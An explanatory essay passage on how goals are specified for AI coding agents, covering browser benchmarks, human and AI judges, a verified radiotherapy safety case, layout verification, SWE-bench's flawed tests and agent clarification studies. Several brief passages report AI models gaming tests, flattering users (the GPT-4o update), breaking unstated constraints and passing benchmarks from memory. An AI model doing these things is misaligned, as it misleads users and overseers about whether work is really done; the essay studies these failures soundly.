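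In June 2026 Chrome scored 61 on the Speedometer 3.1 benchmark, running on one of Apple's newest laptops. Google's *A Double Victory for Web Speed* reports that this was 5% more than about a year earlier, so the old score was around 58. A browser that scored 60 on the same laptop would have beaten Chrome in 2025 and lost to it in 2026. Chrome's score on JetStream 3 rose by 10% in the first months of 2026 alone. Competitors can also study and adopt each other's improvements, because Chromium, Firefox and WebKit all publish their source code.

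Whether a browser is better than its competitors depends on programs outside the system, including versions nobody has written yet, so no proof about the browser's own code could show that it will remain better. The goal therefore lacks two of Dodds's five marks of a useful specification: a clear boundary and stability under change.

A specification could fix the target by requiring a higher Speedometer score than a particular version of Chrome gets on a particular laptop. A coding agent could work towards that, and a machine could check the result. But people who choose a browser next year will compare the new browser with next year's Chrome.

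An existing browser is also a less useful oracle for this goal than for the goal of displaying pages correctly, because when Claude checks SWB against Chromium, any improvement on Chromium looks like a mistake.

### Letting people compare the products

People choose between browsers all the time without defining "better", so perhaps no definition is needed. Human judges could serve as the oracle by comparing two products and saying which they prefer.

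*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to measure how much freelance work AI systems can do. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and product design, each with a client's brief, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work. Three judges compare an AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equally good.

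The team had first tried detailed checklists for each project. These often failed for work such as design because they were underspecified. An AI system could satisfy the items and still produce work that the judges could recognise as below professional standards.

In October 2025, the best system on the index succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index measured this progress without anyone having to write down what makes a floor plan or an advertisement good.

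It is less clear how far the judges agree. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether an AI system's work was good enough, but nearly all of the work was bad at the time, which makes agreement easy. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When judges compared two AI systems and could prefer either one or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. This is well above the 33% expected from chance, and they rarely made opposite choices, but it leaves a lot of room for differences in taste.

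The judges also had a brief and instructions to think like a reasonable client instead of following their own preferences, which is more guidance than the phrase "better than its competitors" provides. Without such guidance, if the three judges were the gamer, the journalist and the accountant, a majority would prefer one browser to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Human judgement is slow, too. Each comparison with a professional's work took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judges need about 137 hours between them to assess one AI system on all 240 projects. That is practical for a benchmark, but not for a group of coding agents that changes a browser thousands of times a day and must check after each change whether the browser improved.

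An AI judge would be much faster, and the benchmark's developers built one. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they adjusted it to match human judges on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. So an AI judge could help agents choose between two versions of a browser, but it would be a poor guide to whether either was good enough.

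Judges can be wrong. In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice this, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably. Human judges can also be fooled or flattered. The GPT-4o update did well with users partly because it told them what they wanted to hear, and side-by-side comparisons are among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests.

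Some qualities also take too long to appear in a short comparison. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs whose results take time to assess, such as improving a website's search ranking, and jobs that are hard to inspect in their web-based tool, such as programming a website's server-side code. A browser's security is both slow to assess and hard to inspect, so people who compare two browsers for an afternoon could prefer the one that leaks their passwords.

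## Radiotherapy software and page layout: specifying the parts but not the purpose

Nobody has formally defined a better browser, an attractive web page or a machine that cures cancer, but researchers have proved useful things about page layouts and the software that controls a radiotherapy machine. People often ask Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist who studies page layout, how a design that is partly a matter of taste could follow a specification in pure logic. Panchekha answers that most programs have many specifications, at different levels, and the lower ones can be formal even when the highest can't.

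The whole top-level specification of a Fibonacci program is that it computes the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Very different programs satisfy this specification. One repeatedly adds the last two numbers. Another repeatedly multiplies a matrix (a small grid of numbers) by itself and reads the answer from a corner of the result. The second program needs a correct way to multiply matrices, which has its own specification. Users never see that specification, but developers can check separately that the program meets it.

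They could do the same if nobody knew how to specify the top level. Dodds would probably accept this point, since the Galois essay praises Rust's one-line specification of memory safety, which also does not state a program's purpose.

### Turning off a neutron beam

The University of Washington Medical Center has a machine that uses neutron beams to treat tumours that resist ordinary radiotherapy. Lehnert (2026), in *Neutron Dosimetry and Intensity Modulated Neutron Therapy (IMNT)*, reports that the machine has treated over 3,500 patients since 1984. Panchekha writes that no one knows enough about the world to prove that the machine cures cancer, but that people can prove that its beam turns on and off when it should.

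Around 2015, researchers at the university set out to do this with the machine's engineers. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, by Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, adopts an approach from Jackson, who also analysed the Warsaw landing. Engineers state what the system must guarantee, then use evidence about each part to argue explicitly that the guarantee holds. The researchers chose to guarantee that, during treatment, the beam turns off if any physical setting moves outside the tolerances in the patient's prescription, unless the operator has overridden the shut-off. The override lets treatment continue when a sensor gives a false alarm.

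Suppose the couch on which the patient lies turns too far:

1. A small computer measures the couch's angle and sends it over a network to the control software.
2. The control software compares the angle with the prescription and sends a message to a logic controller, an industrial computer that operates electrical switches.
3. The logic controller cuts the current to a coil, which opens a safety relay.
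4. The open relay cuts power to the particle accelerator, and the beam stops.

No single tool could check software, wiring and machinery together. The researchers therefore wrote a model of the whole system in the specification language Alloy and gave each part a property of its own. They then had to show that

S ⇒ P

where S is the model, with all the properties of the parts, and P is the guarantee about the beam. Alloy's analyser searches for a counterexample, a sequence of events in which every part does what the model requires and the beam still stays on when it shouldn't. The researchers limited the search to ten events, which was enough for every treatment scenario they knew of.

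An early version of the model failed this check. The analyser found a sequence in which the network lost a message and the beam stayed on. The model allowed this because it did not state that the network must deliver every message. The researchers also checked that the model allowed ordinary treatments, since a machine whose beam never came on would satisfy P, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies the correctness condition for compilers.

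The researchers then needed evidence that the real parts had the properties in the model. They accepted different kinds of evidence for different parts:

| Part | Required property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Starts the shut-off when a reading is out of tolerance | Automatic proof for every state and input |
| Connection to the logic controller | Links the software's signal to the right switch | Automatic check of the program and its start-up script |
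| Logic controller | Cuts the current to the coil when that switch is open | Automatic check of every path from the power source to the coil |
| Network, safety relays and embedded computers | Work as the model assumes | Review by a named expert |

Another program runs the checks and passes the results to Alloy. It gives all evidence equal weight, whether an expert's note or a proof, so a person has to decide whether each item is good enough. The model and tools totaled only 2,700 lines of code, and a full check took less than an hour on a laptop.

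The work exposed two dangerous faults in the new control software. One concerned the angle from which the beam enters the patient. The software should have treated 0° and 360° as equal because they are the same direction. Instead, it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as equal, including 160° and 200°, so the beam could have stayed on while pointing in the wrong direction. The machine's engineers had already found this fault in an early production run, but they told the researchers only that a bug involved this angle. The automatic proof then failed and produced an example of the fault.

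The engineers didn't know about the other fault. A library function left out the last item of a range, contrary to its documentation, and the control software worked only because of this mistake. Upgrading to a corrected library could have left the beam on when it should have turned off.

Demanding evidence for every property also revealed an error in the model. It included a relay that didn't exist, which the researchers discovered when they tried to look up its number.

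None of this shows that the treatment works. Following a prescription helps only if the prescription is right, and Ernst and colleagues note that the software also loads prescriptions from a database. If it loaded one incorrectly, a patient could receive too much radiation. The hospital's measurements address part of this problem. Lehnert describes how staff check each patient's treatment plan by measuring the dose it delivers. They also irradiate a plastic plate and compare the resulting radioactivity with a simulation. Clinical research is still needed to show whether the dose helps the patient.

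### Text that doesn't overlap

A web page's purpose includes being attractive and usable, and Panchekha considers that purpose "as far as we know now, unformalizable". But a designer turns it into broad decisions, such as using two columns, toolbars and a footer, and then into finer ones, such as putting the footer's links on the left and the address on the right, and choosing a shade of blue. In *Research Statement*, Panchekha suggests treating a designer's mock-up as a specification, because it shows which items line up, which are equally tall and which sit below others. A machine could check a finished page against those relationships without knowing why the designer chose them.

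HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, had a fault that such a check could catch. When a visitor with poor eyesight enlarged the text to 120%, the search button nearly disappeared. Panchekha's university lecture *Web Pages* (2020) states the missing requirement as a formal rule that the search bar and button must be inside the toolbar whenever the text zoom is at most 200% and the window is at least 800 pixels wide. "Inside" means that the button's left edge is no further left than the toolbar's, with similar conditions for the other edges.

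A tester would usually try a few sizes and look at the results. VizAssert, a tool that Panchekha and others built, covers all of them by treating the window size and text zoom as unknowns. Suppose that a toolbar is 480 pixels wide and holds a label of 200 pixels and a button of 120, both of which grow with the text. At zoom z, they fit if

200z + 120z ≤ 480

and so only if z is at most 1.5. Someone who tested the page at 100% and 150% would find nothing wrong. A solver looking for any z up to 2 that breaks the rule could return 1.6, at which the contents need 512 pixels.

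Real pages need far more equations, because text wraps and elements affect one another's positions. Panchekha had to formalise a large part of CSS, including rules that had existed only in English and in browsers' code. This is part of the formal browser that Dodds's aliens demanded. VizAssert's proofs are only as reliable as this formalisation, which Panchekha checked against thousands of conformance tests and against real browsers. Some of the differences turned out to be browser bugs.

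Panchekha, Geller and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying that web pages have accessible layout*, wrote 14 rules based on published guidelines for accessibility and mobile use from Apple, Google and the US Department of Justice. Typical rules require text to be at least 14 pixels tall, text not to overlap, and larger headings to mark more important sections. On 62 professionally designed pages, their tool VizAssert found 64 distinct errors and gave 13 false alarms, so about five in six of its warnings were right.

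Some rules didn't apply to some pages, which left 476 combinations of rule and page to check. According to Panchekha's lecture, VizAssert proved that the page obeyed the rule in 81% of them and reached the 30-minute time limit in 2%. These are good results, but the pages were templates from a design site, and the researchers used only those that kept to the part of CSS they had formalised, so we can't tell from the results how well the tool would do on a typical shopping site.

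Large pages were also too slow to check as a whole. *Modular verification of web page layout* (Panchekha, Ernst and colleagues, 2019) divides a page into components and gives each its own specification, as the neutron project did with the parts of its machine. A menu's specification might be that its buttons don't overlap as long as the rest of the page leaves the menu enough width. The tool proves this once, then only checks that each page provides the width. On one large page, this cut the checking time from hours to seconds.

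### A conference site with a perfect score

A page can pass all its checks and still not work for the people who use it. Axess Lab's *Loveable's AI built a 100% accessible site* describes a conference website that someone made with the AI tool Lovable. The site's creator asked the tool to prioritize accessibility but gave no detailed requirements. An automated checker gave the site 100% for accessibility.

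Daniel, who works at Axess Lab, then tried to buy a ticket with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. The ticket window opened, but the screen reader kept reading the page underneath. Daniel swiped from item to item, as many users do, but stayed on that page. Dragging a finger across the screen eventually worked, but people who navigate with a keyboard or a braille display may not have that option.

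A better checker would have caught some of the site's faults, such as headings that skipped a level. Another fault came from following the usual rule that screen readers should announce parts of a page that change. The site's security check kept changing, so the screen reader repeatedly interrupted Daniel to announce it.

The site's creator fixed many of the problems within about ten minutes of hearing about them. Somebody could also turn the worst one into a formal rule, for example that the screen reader must stay inside a window while the window is open. But nobody can prove that the list of rules is then complete. In the neutron model, Alloy could reveal a missing rule about lost messages because the researchers had formally stated the overall guarantee. No such statement exists for a usable page, so people discover missing rules by watching users. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*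 (2026) cites a study in which version 2.0 of the main international accessibility guidelines covered only about half the problems blind users met.

Some rules are also hard to agree on. In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) used language models to check 300 AI-generated web pages for faults that automated checkers miss, and found 541. A typical fault was an image described as "image", which satisfies a rule that every image must have a description. When four trained experts judged such cases, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for instance, about whether "company logo" describes a logo well enough.

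This matters more when a program is searching for a high score. matuzo.at's *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* describes a page that scored 100 for accessibility even though its text was nearly invisible and it did not respond to mouse or keyboard. The checker's developers later closed two of the loopholes, but small changes to the page got round both fixes. Calò and colleagues warn that rewarding language models for such scores could teach them to write descriptions that are present but empty.

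### Handing unfinished specifications to a person

Panchekha also applies the idea of levels to program synthesis. People can write programs of a million lines because they never choose all the lines at once. They break a specification into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, until each piece is as simple as "increment x". SuSLik, a synthesis tool for programs that modify data in memory, works similarly. It applies rules to a formal specification, some of which add code while others only rewrite what remains to be done.

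A tool that generates programs from specifications normally produces either a finished program or nothing useful. Panchekha proposes that a tool that gets stuck could instead give a person the smaller specifications it has reached and estimates are achievable. The person can use their own knowledge to implement them, so the specifications can leave out details a machine would need. This reverses sketching, an existing method in which a person breaks up the problem and the computer fills in the pieces.

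For sorting, a useful subproblem is "insert one number into a sorted list, and keep it sorted". It is easier than the original problem, and solving it nearly finishes the program. "Sort the list, then do nothing" is also a valid division, but its first step is still the whole problem. A tool could also keep splitting the problem into lists of length one, two, three and so on, and never finish. Panchekha has no general test that separates useful divisions from useless ones, and points out that some steps, such as "come up with a data structure", are hard to express in simple logics.

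The proposal also needs a formal specification to start from. For the conference site, Lovable first had to translate "accessible" into particular headings, buttons and windows. It did so without any proof that together they would let Daniel buy a ticket.

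## Bug fixes and coding tasks: test suites as the statement of the goal

Few programmers write formal specifications, but most write tests. When they fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the old program and passes on the repaired one. A tool can take such tests as its whole goal and look for any change to the program that makes them all pass, so nobody has to state what the program is for or what was wrong with it.

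A repair tool needs at least one failing test, which shows the bug, and some passing tests, which check that the repair doesn't break anything else. GenProg, the tool that made a sorting program pass its tests by returning empty lists, tries mutations of the faulty code. A coding agent instead reads the code and writes a change, but the same tests determine whether either repair is accepted.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, and correct only if it does what the developers intended, which somebody usually has to check by hand. As *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains, the tests only partly describe the intended behaviour, so a plausible patch can still fail a test outside the suite.

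### GenProg's repairs under inspection

For years, most evaluations of repair tools only counted plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers seldom measured correctness until Smith and colleagues did so in 2015. A patch overfits if it passes the tests but fails on other inputs that matter, much as Claude's C compiler failed on some randomly generated programs.

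Also in 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes what they did. They first found errors in the software that had run the tests in the original evaluations. It had accepted some patches that didn't even pass all the tests. They corrected these errors and then checked which of the plausible patches were correct. The benchmark contained 105 bugs and other code changes, and *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) gives the counts:

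| Tool | Correct patch | Plausible but wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 |
| AE | 3 | 24 |

Most of the plausible patches, including every correct one, were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality.

An invented example shows why deletion works so well. An online shop subtracts the value of a customer's voucher from the price, but doesn't check whether the voucher has expired. The shop has two tests:

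- A $50 order without a voucher should cost $50. The program passes.
- A $50 order with an expired $10 voucher should cost $50. The program fails, because it charges $40.

The developers want the program to check the date. But if a tool deletes the line that subtracts the voucher, both tests pass, and customers can no longer use any voucher. The tool will probably find this patch first, because it takes one deletion, whereas a date check needs new code. A third test, with a valid voucher, would rule out the deletion, but the developers may never have written one because valid vouchers had always worked.

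Qi and colleagues also built a tool called Kali, which does almost nothing except remove functionality. *Astor* (2018) describes a Java version that deletes code, makes functions return early, and replaces conditions with "true" or "false". In the shop example, it could replace "the customer has a voucher" with "false". Kali generated at least as many correct patches as GenProg, RSRepair or AE, so the more elaborate searches in those tools apparently helped very little.

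Better tests alone would not have been enough to make these tools work well. Two later tools, SPR and Prophet, correctly patched some of the same bugs, but with changes that the three older tools could not make. With stricter tests, GenProg would probably have produced fewer wrong patches, but not many more correct ones.

Other researchers tried to reduce overfitting by generating extra tests automatically. One study found that this worked against regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work. The old program can serve as the oracle for these tests, so if it accepted valid vouchers, the new one should too. But the old program gives the wrong answer for expired vouchers, so somebody has to supply the right one.

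Checking patches by hand is slow and can go wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) applied the methods of GenProg and Kali to Java programs, and a single analyst judged each patch because the work was tedious.

### SWE-bench: tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses tests to measure how well language models fix real software. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, which come from the developers' solution.

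The model therefore works from a statement of the goal in English, but the benchmark scores it against hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows how much the two can differ. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, so a model that made the setting work would have failed.

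OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much, and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons. These figures probably overstate the problem, since one reviewer's objection out of three was enough to discard a task. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

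Companies then used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of progress for about 18 months. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a model that gave its function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three reported problems at once, but the task described only one of them.

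The defective tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Some models passed defective tasks anyway, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it already had information about the setting from a later version of Django, the web framework it was repairing. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the description, for at least some tasks. A model can therefore meet an unstated requirement because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified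 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249. Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as before, but some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

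The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. Models also sometimes game tests, which makes a high score even harder to interpret.

OpenAI blames the way these benchmarks reuse existing work. Developers write a test to check one particular change rather than to define what every acceptable solution must do. But writing the tasks from scratch doesn't solve the problem. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified descriptions in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, whose creators had written and reviewed each description themselves.

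Adding every missing detail can also reveal too much. If a description names all the functions that the tests use, a model no longer has to guess the names, but the description may also show how the developers solved the problem. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tries to separate the names a model needs from those that give away part of the solution.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

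Even good tests cover only part of what a project's maintainers want from a change. The maintainers read each proposed change, known as a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the shared code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with this kind of review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of tasks. METR staff read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a project could merge without changes. The tasks were demanding, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines.

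METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had real maintainers review much smaller changes, averaging about 17 lines. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

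The adjustment is large because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would count this as 50%. Maintainers judge patches better than test suites do, but their judgments are evidently inconsistent.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the reported problem, and others because they solved it but broke something else. Many rejected changes worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its passing patches more often failed to solve the problem. METR saw the later Claude models improve mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

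More thorough tests could catch a patch that doesn't solve the problem, as a third test would in the voucher example. Bad code is harder to catch, and Regehr knows of no good automatic check for sound architecture or needless complexity.

The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. So in this sample, the tests accepted unmergeable patches far more often than they rejected good ones. OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where such tests are most likely to turn up.

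METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so maintainers would probably merge a larger share of code from current models.

### Requests with details removed

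SWE-bench left out requirements by accident. Other studies have removed them on purpose to test whether an agent notices the gap and asks about it, or guesses.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified as vague summaries. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full report, but they almost never did unless the instructions mentioned questions.

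Even when the instructions allowed questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the vague reports, Claude Haiku 3.5 asked none for 97%, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama 3.1 asked questions about 43% of the vague reports and 46% of the complete ones, so it was no more likely to ask when details were missing. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4, which made the right choice about whether to ask in 89% of cases when told that questions were critical to success.

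Asking the simulated user questions helped every model. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. Part of this gain may be because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which people who report bugs often don't know.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made smaller cuts, removing one or two details from tasks in SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. On 100 altered versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and its success rate did not rise, but it was already at 79% without asking. These rates count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded, so they make the agents look more reliable than a user would find them.

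Replacing a detail with a vague phrase could do more harm than deleting it. An agent that reads "the file" may pick the wrong one without asking, but if no file is mentioned, it may ask which one to use.

Agents can also ask too much. In another of the benchmarks, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The extra questions improved its results, but the average question helped less. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that users can't answer every question, and that irrelevant answers can cancel out what an agent gains from useful ones.

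The effect of a gap in a task description depends heavily on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and removed the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as a ban on reading certain files. It tested two DeepSeek V4 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees).

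| Information given | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents without a stated goal failed to finish, so a user would have noticed that something was wrong. Some had stopped to ask questions and got no answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the success rate of agents without a stated goal from 12.5% to about 37%.

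Agents that weren't told the constraints finished the task as often as those with full instructions, but none of their 2,880 runs both finished the task and obeyed the constraints. This is partly because the tasks were designed to include tools that could break the constraints. Still, the same agents nearly always obeyed a constraint once they were told about it. Anyone who looked only at the finished work could have missed the violations, much as the voucher tests miss the deleted feature.

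### When a guess is good enough

People leave most of their requirements unstated, and this usually works. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers have always done this. A programmer who adds a library rarely reads its thousands of lines of code, and relies instead on a short description and many unwritten assumptions. Most requests to a language model also resemble earlier ones, so a model that has learned the usual conventions can often supply what the user left out.

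In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left different requirements out of the prompts and checked the answers of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

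The models did best on format, where conventions are common, guessing 70.7% of requirements such as starting with a summary. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which matter only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Users are also likely to forget these requirements, and a quick check of a few answers is likely to miss them.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement today may also stop meeting it after an update. When companies updated their models, large drops in how often the models met a requirement were almost twice as likely for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce answers that people could skim. This may not matter to someone who uses an answer once, but a company that builds a product on the model could find that its product suddenly behaves differently.

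When Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt, these models' performance fell by up to 19%, so writing everything down did not fully solve the problem. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but someone still has to think of the requirements.

Software projects contain many clues that help a model guess what a task leaves out. An agent can read the surrounding code, copy its conventions and run the program to reproduce an error. This probably explains much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 79% success rate on the altered SWE-bench Pro tasks without asking questions. But some apparent guesses come from memory. Qwen 3 Coder filled several gaps in Ambig-SWE from what it already knew, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its score. Memory would help less on a private project that no model has seen.

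Guesses did very badly when clients wanted new software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. They gave coding agents an incomplete first request and a simulated client to question, and then tested the finished programs. A program had to pass every test. For two of the nine models, they also tried giving the agent no client, or giving it the complete requirements at the start:

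| Model | No client | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine after questioning the client, with 67%.

The 6% and 5% should be read with care, because the tests require a program to start in a certain way and accept certain inputs. An agent that can't ask may guess these details wrong even if it has understood what the client needs. Li and colleagues also excluded design work that tests couldn't judge objectively. The remaining jobs still involved decisions that no convention settles. In an example they invented, the client for a booking program has to say which cancellations qualify for a refund. A model that knows how most businesses handle refunds may still get this client's rule wrong.

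Good questions help an agent only if the client can answer them. The simulated client always could, because the researchers had reconstructed the complete requirements from finished conversations between real clients and freelancers. In those conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may have known about these requirements earlier and not mentioned them, but others may have discovered them only once the work was under way.

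## Verified programs: proofs of specifications that may be wrong or incomplete

Proofs cover the inputs that test suites miss, but they used to take too much work for most software. The team behind the verified kernel seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

The post also shows how far the cost has fallen. Its author wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean, including a function that builds a decoding table. Fast decoding code relies on properties of this table, for example that every entry leads to another valid entry. The author stated four such properties, and several language models could prove them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription. However, the models had to change some of the author's code to make the proofs easier.

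*AutoSpec* (2026) tested eight coding agents on 159 tasks in which the program and its specification already existed and only the proof was missing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 73.0% of them. All eight agents did worse on the more complex tasks, so proofs still take effort, but little enough that the specification is often the harder part.

### Secure program synthesis

Secure program synthesis means generating software automatically along with a guarantee that it is secure. This takes three things: a program S, a specification φ of what "secure" means for that program, and a proof P that S satisfies φ. In symbols:

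P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

A proof assistant that uses no AI checks P, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the program or the proof. But it can't determine whether φ is the right specification. An online shop could be provably immune to SQL injection and still let one customer open another's orders, because nobody wrote a rule against it.

People who promoted this research in 2026 called specification the biggest obstacle. They argued that formal methods researchers tend to choose systems such as voting software, trading platforms and chips, and that ordinary applications such as Apple Notes or Slack are roughly a hundred times harder. One reason is that correctness is clearer for the traditional targets. For example, a trading platform should complete each transaction exactly once, within a time limit. They are also nearly self-contained, whereas an ordinary application may depend on a database,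 a payment processor and an AI provider. A proof about the application has to assume something about each.

Some rules for a notes application are easy to state, such as that a saved note stays until the user deletes it. But if someone edits the same note on a phone and a laptop while both are offline, the application could keep the later edit, keep both versions, or try to merge them. Each rule can be written formally, but somebody has to choose one, and then make a similar choice for every other feature. The proponents are probably right that this takes more work than specifying how to count votes, though nobody has measured the factor of a hundred. Voting software also has difficult requirements, such as ballot secrecy, which depends partly on people and machines outside the program.

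A library of ready-made security rules would be of limited help, because a rule has to refer to a particular program's data and operations. For example, "Customers can open only their own orders" has no precise meaning until someone defines what an order is and which operations open one.

### Faults outside the proof

The programming language Lean has its own version of the compression library zlib, called lean-zip, which AI agents wrote and proved correct. Lean (2026) gives the main theorem, which holds for any data up to a chosen maximum size:

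decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is useful but partial, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Other proofs cover the compression format itself, and the agents' version also passed zlib's test suite.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it attack the code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two faults elsewhere.

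One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which had not been verified. This code relied on the size stated in a file's header, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in the C++ code that every Lean program uses to reserve memory, which the proofs assumed was correct. This code added 24 to the requested size without checking for overflow, so a request close to the largest possible number wrapped around to a small one, and the program reserved about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

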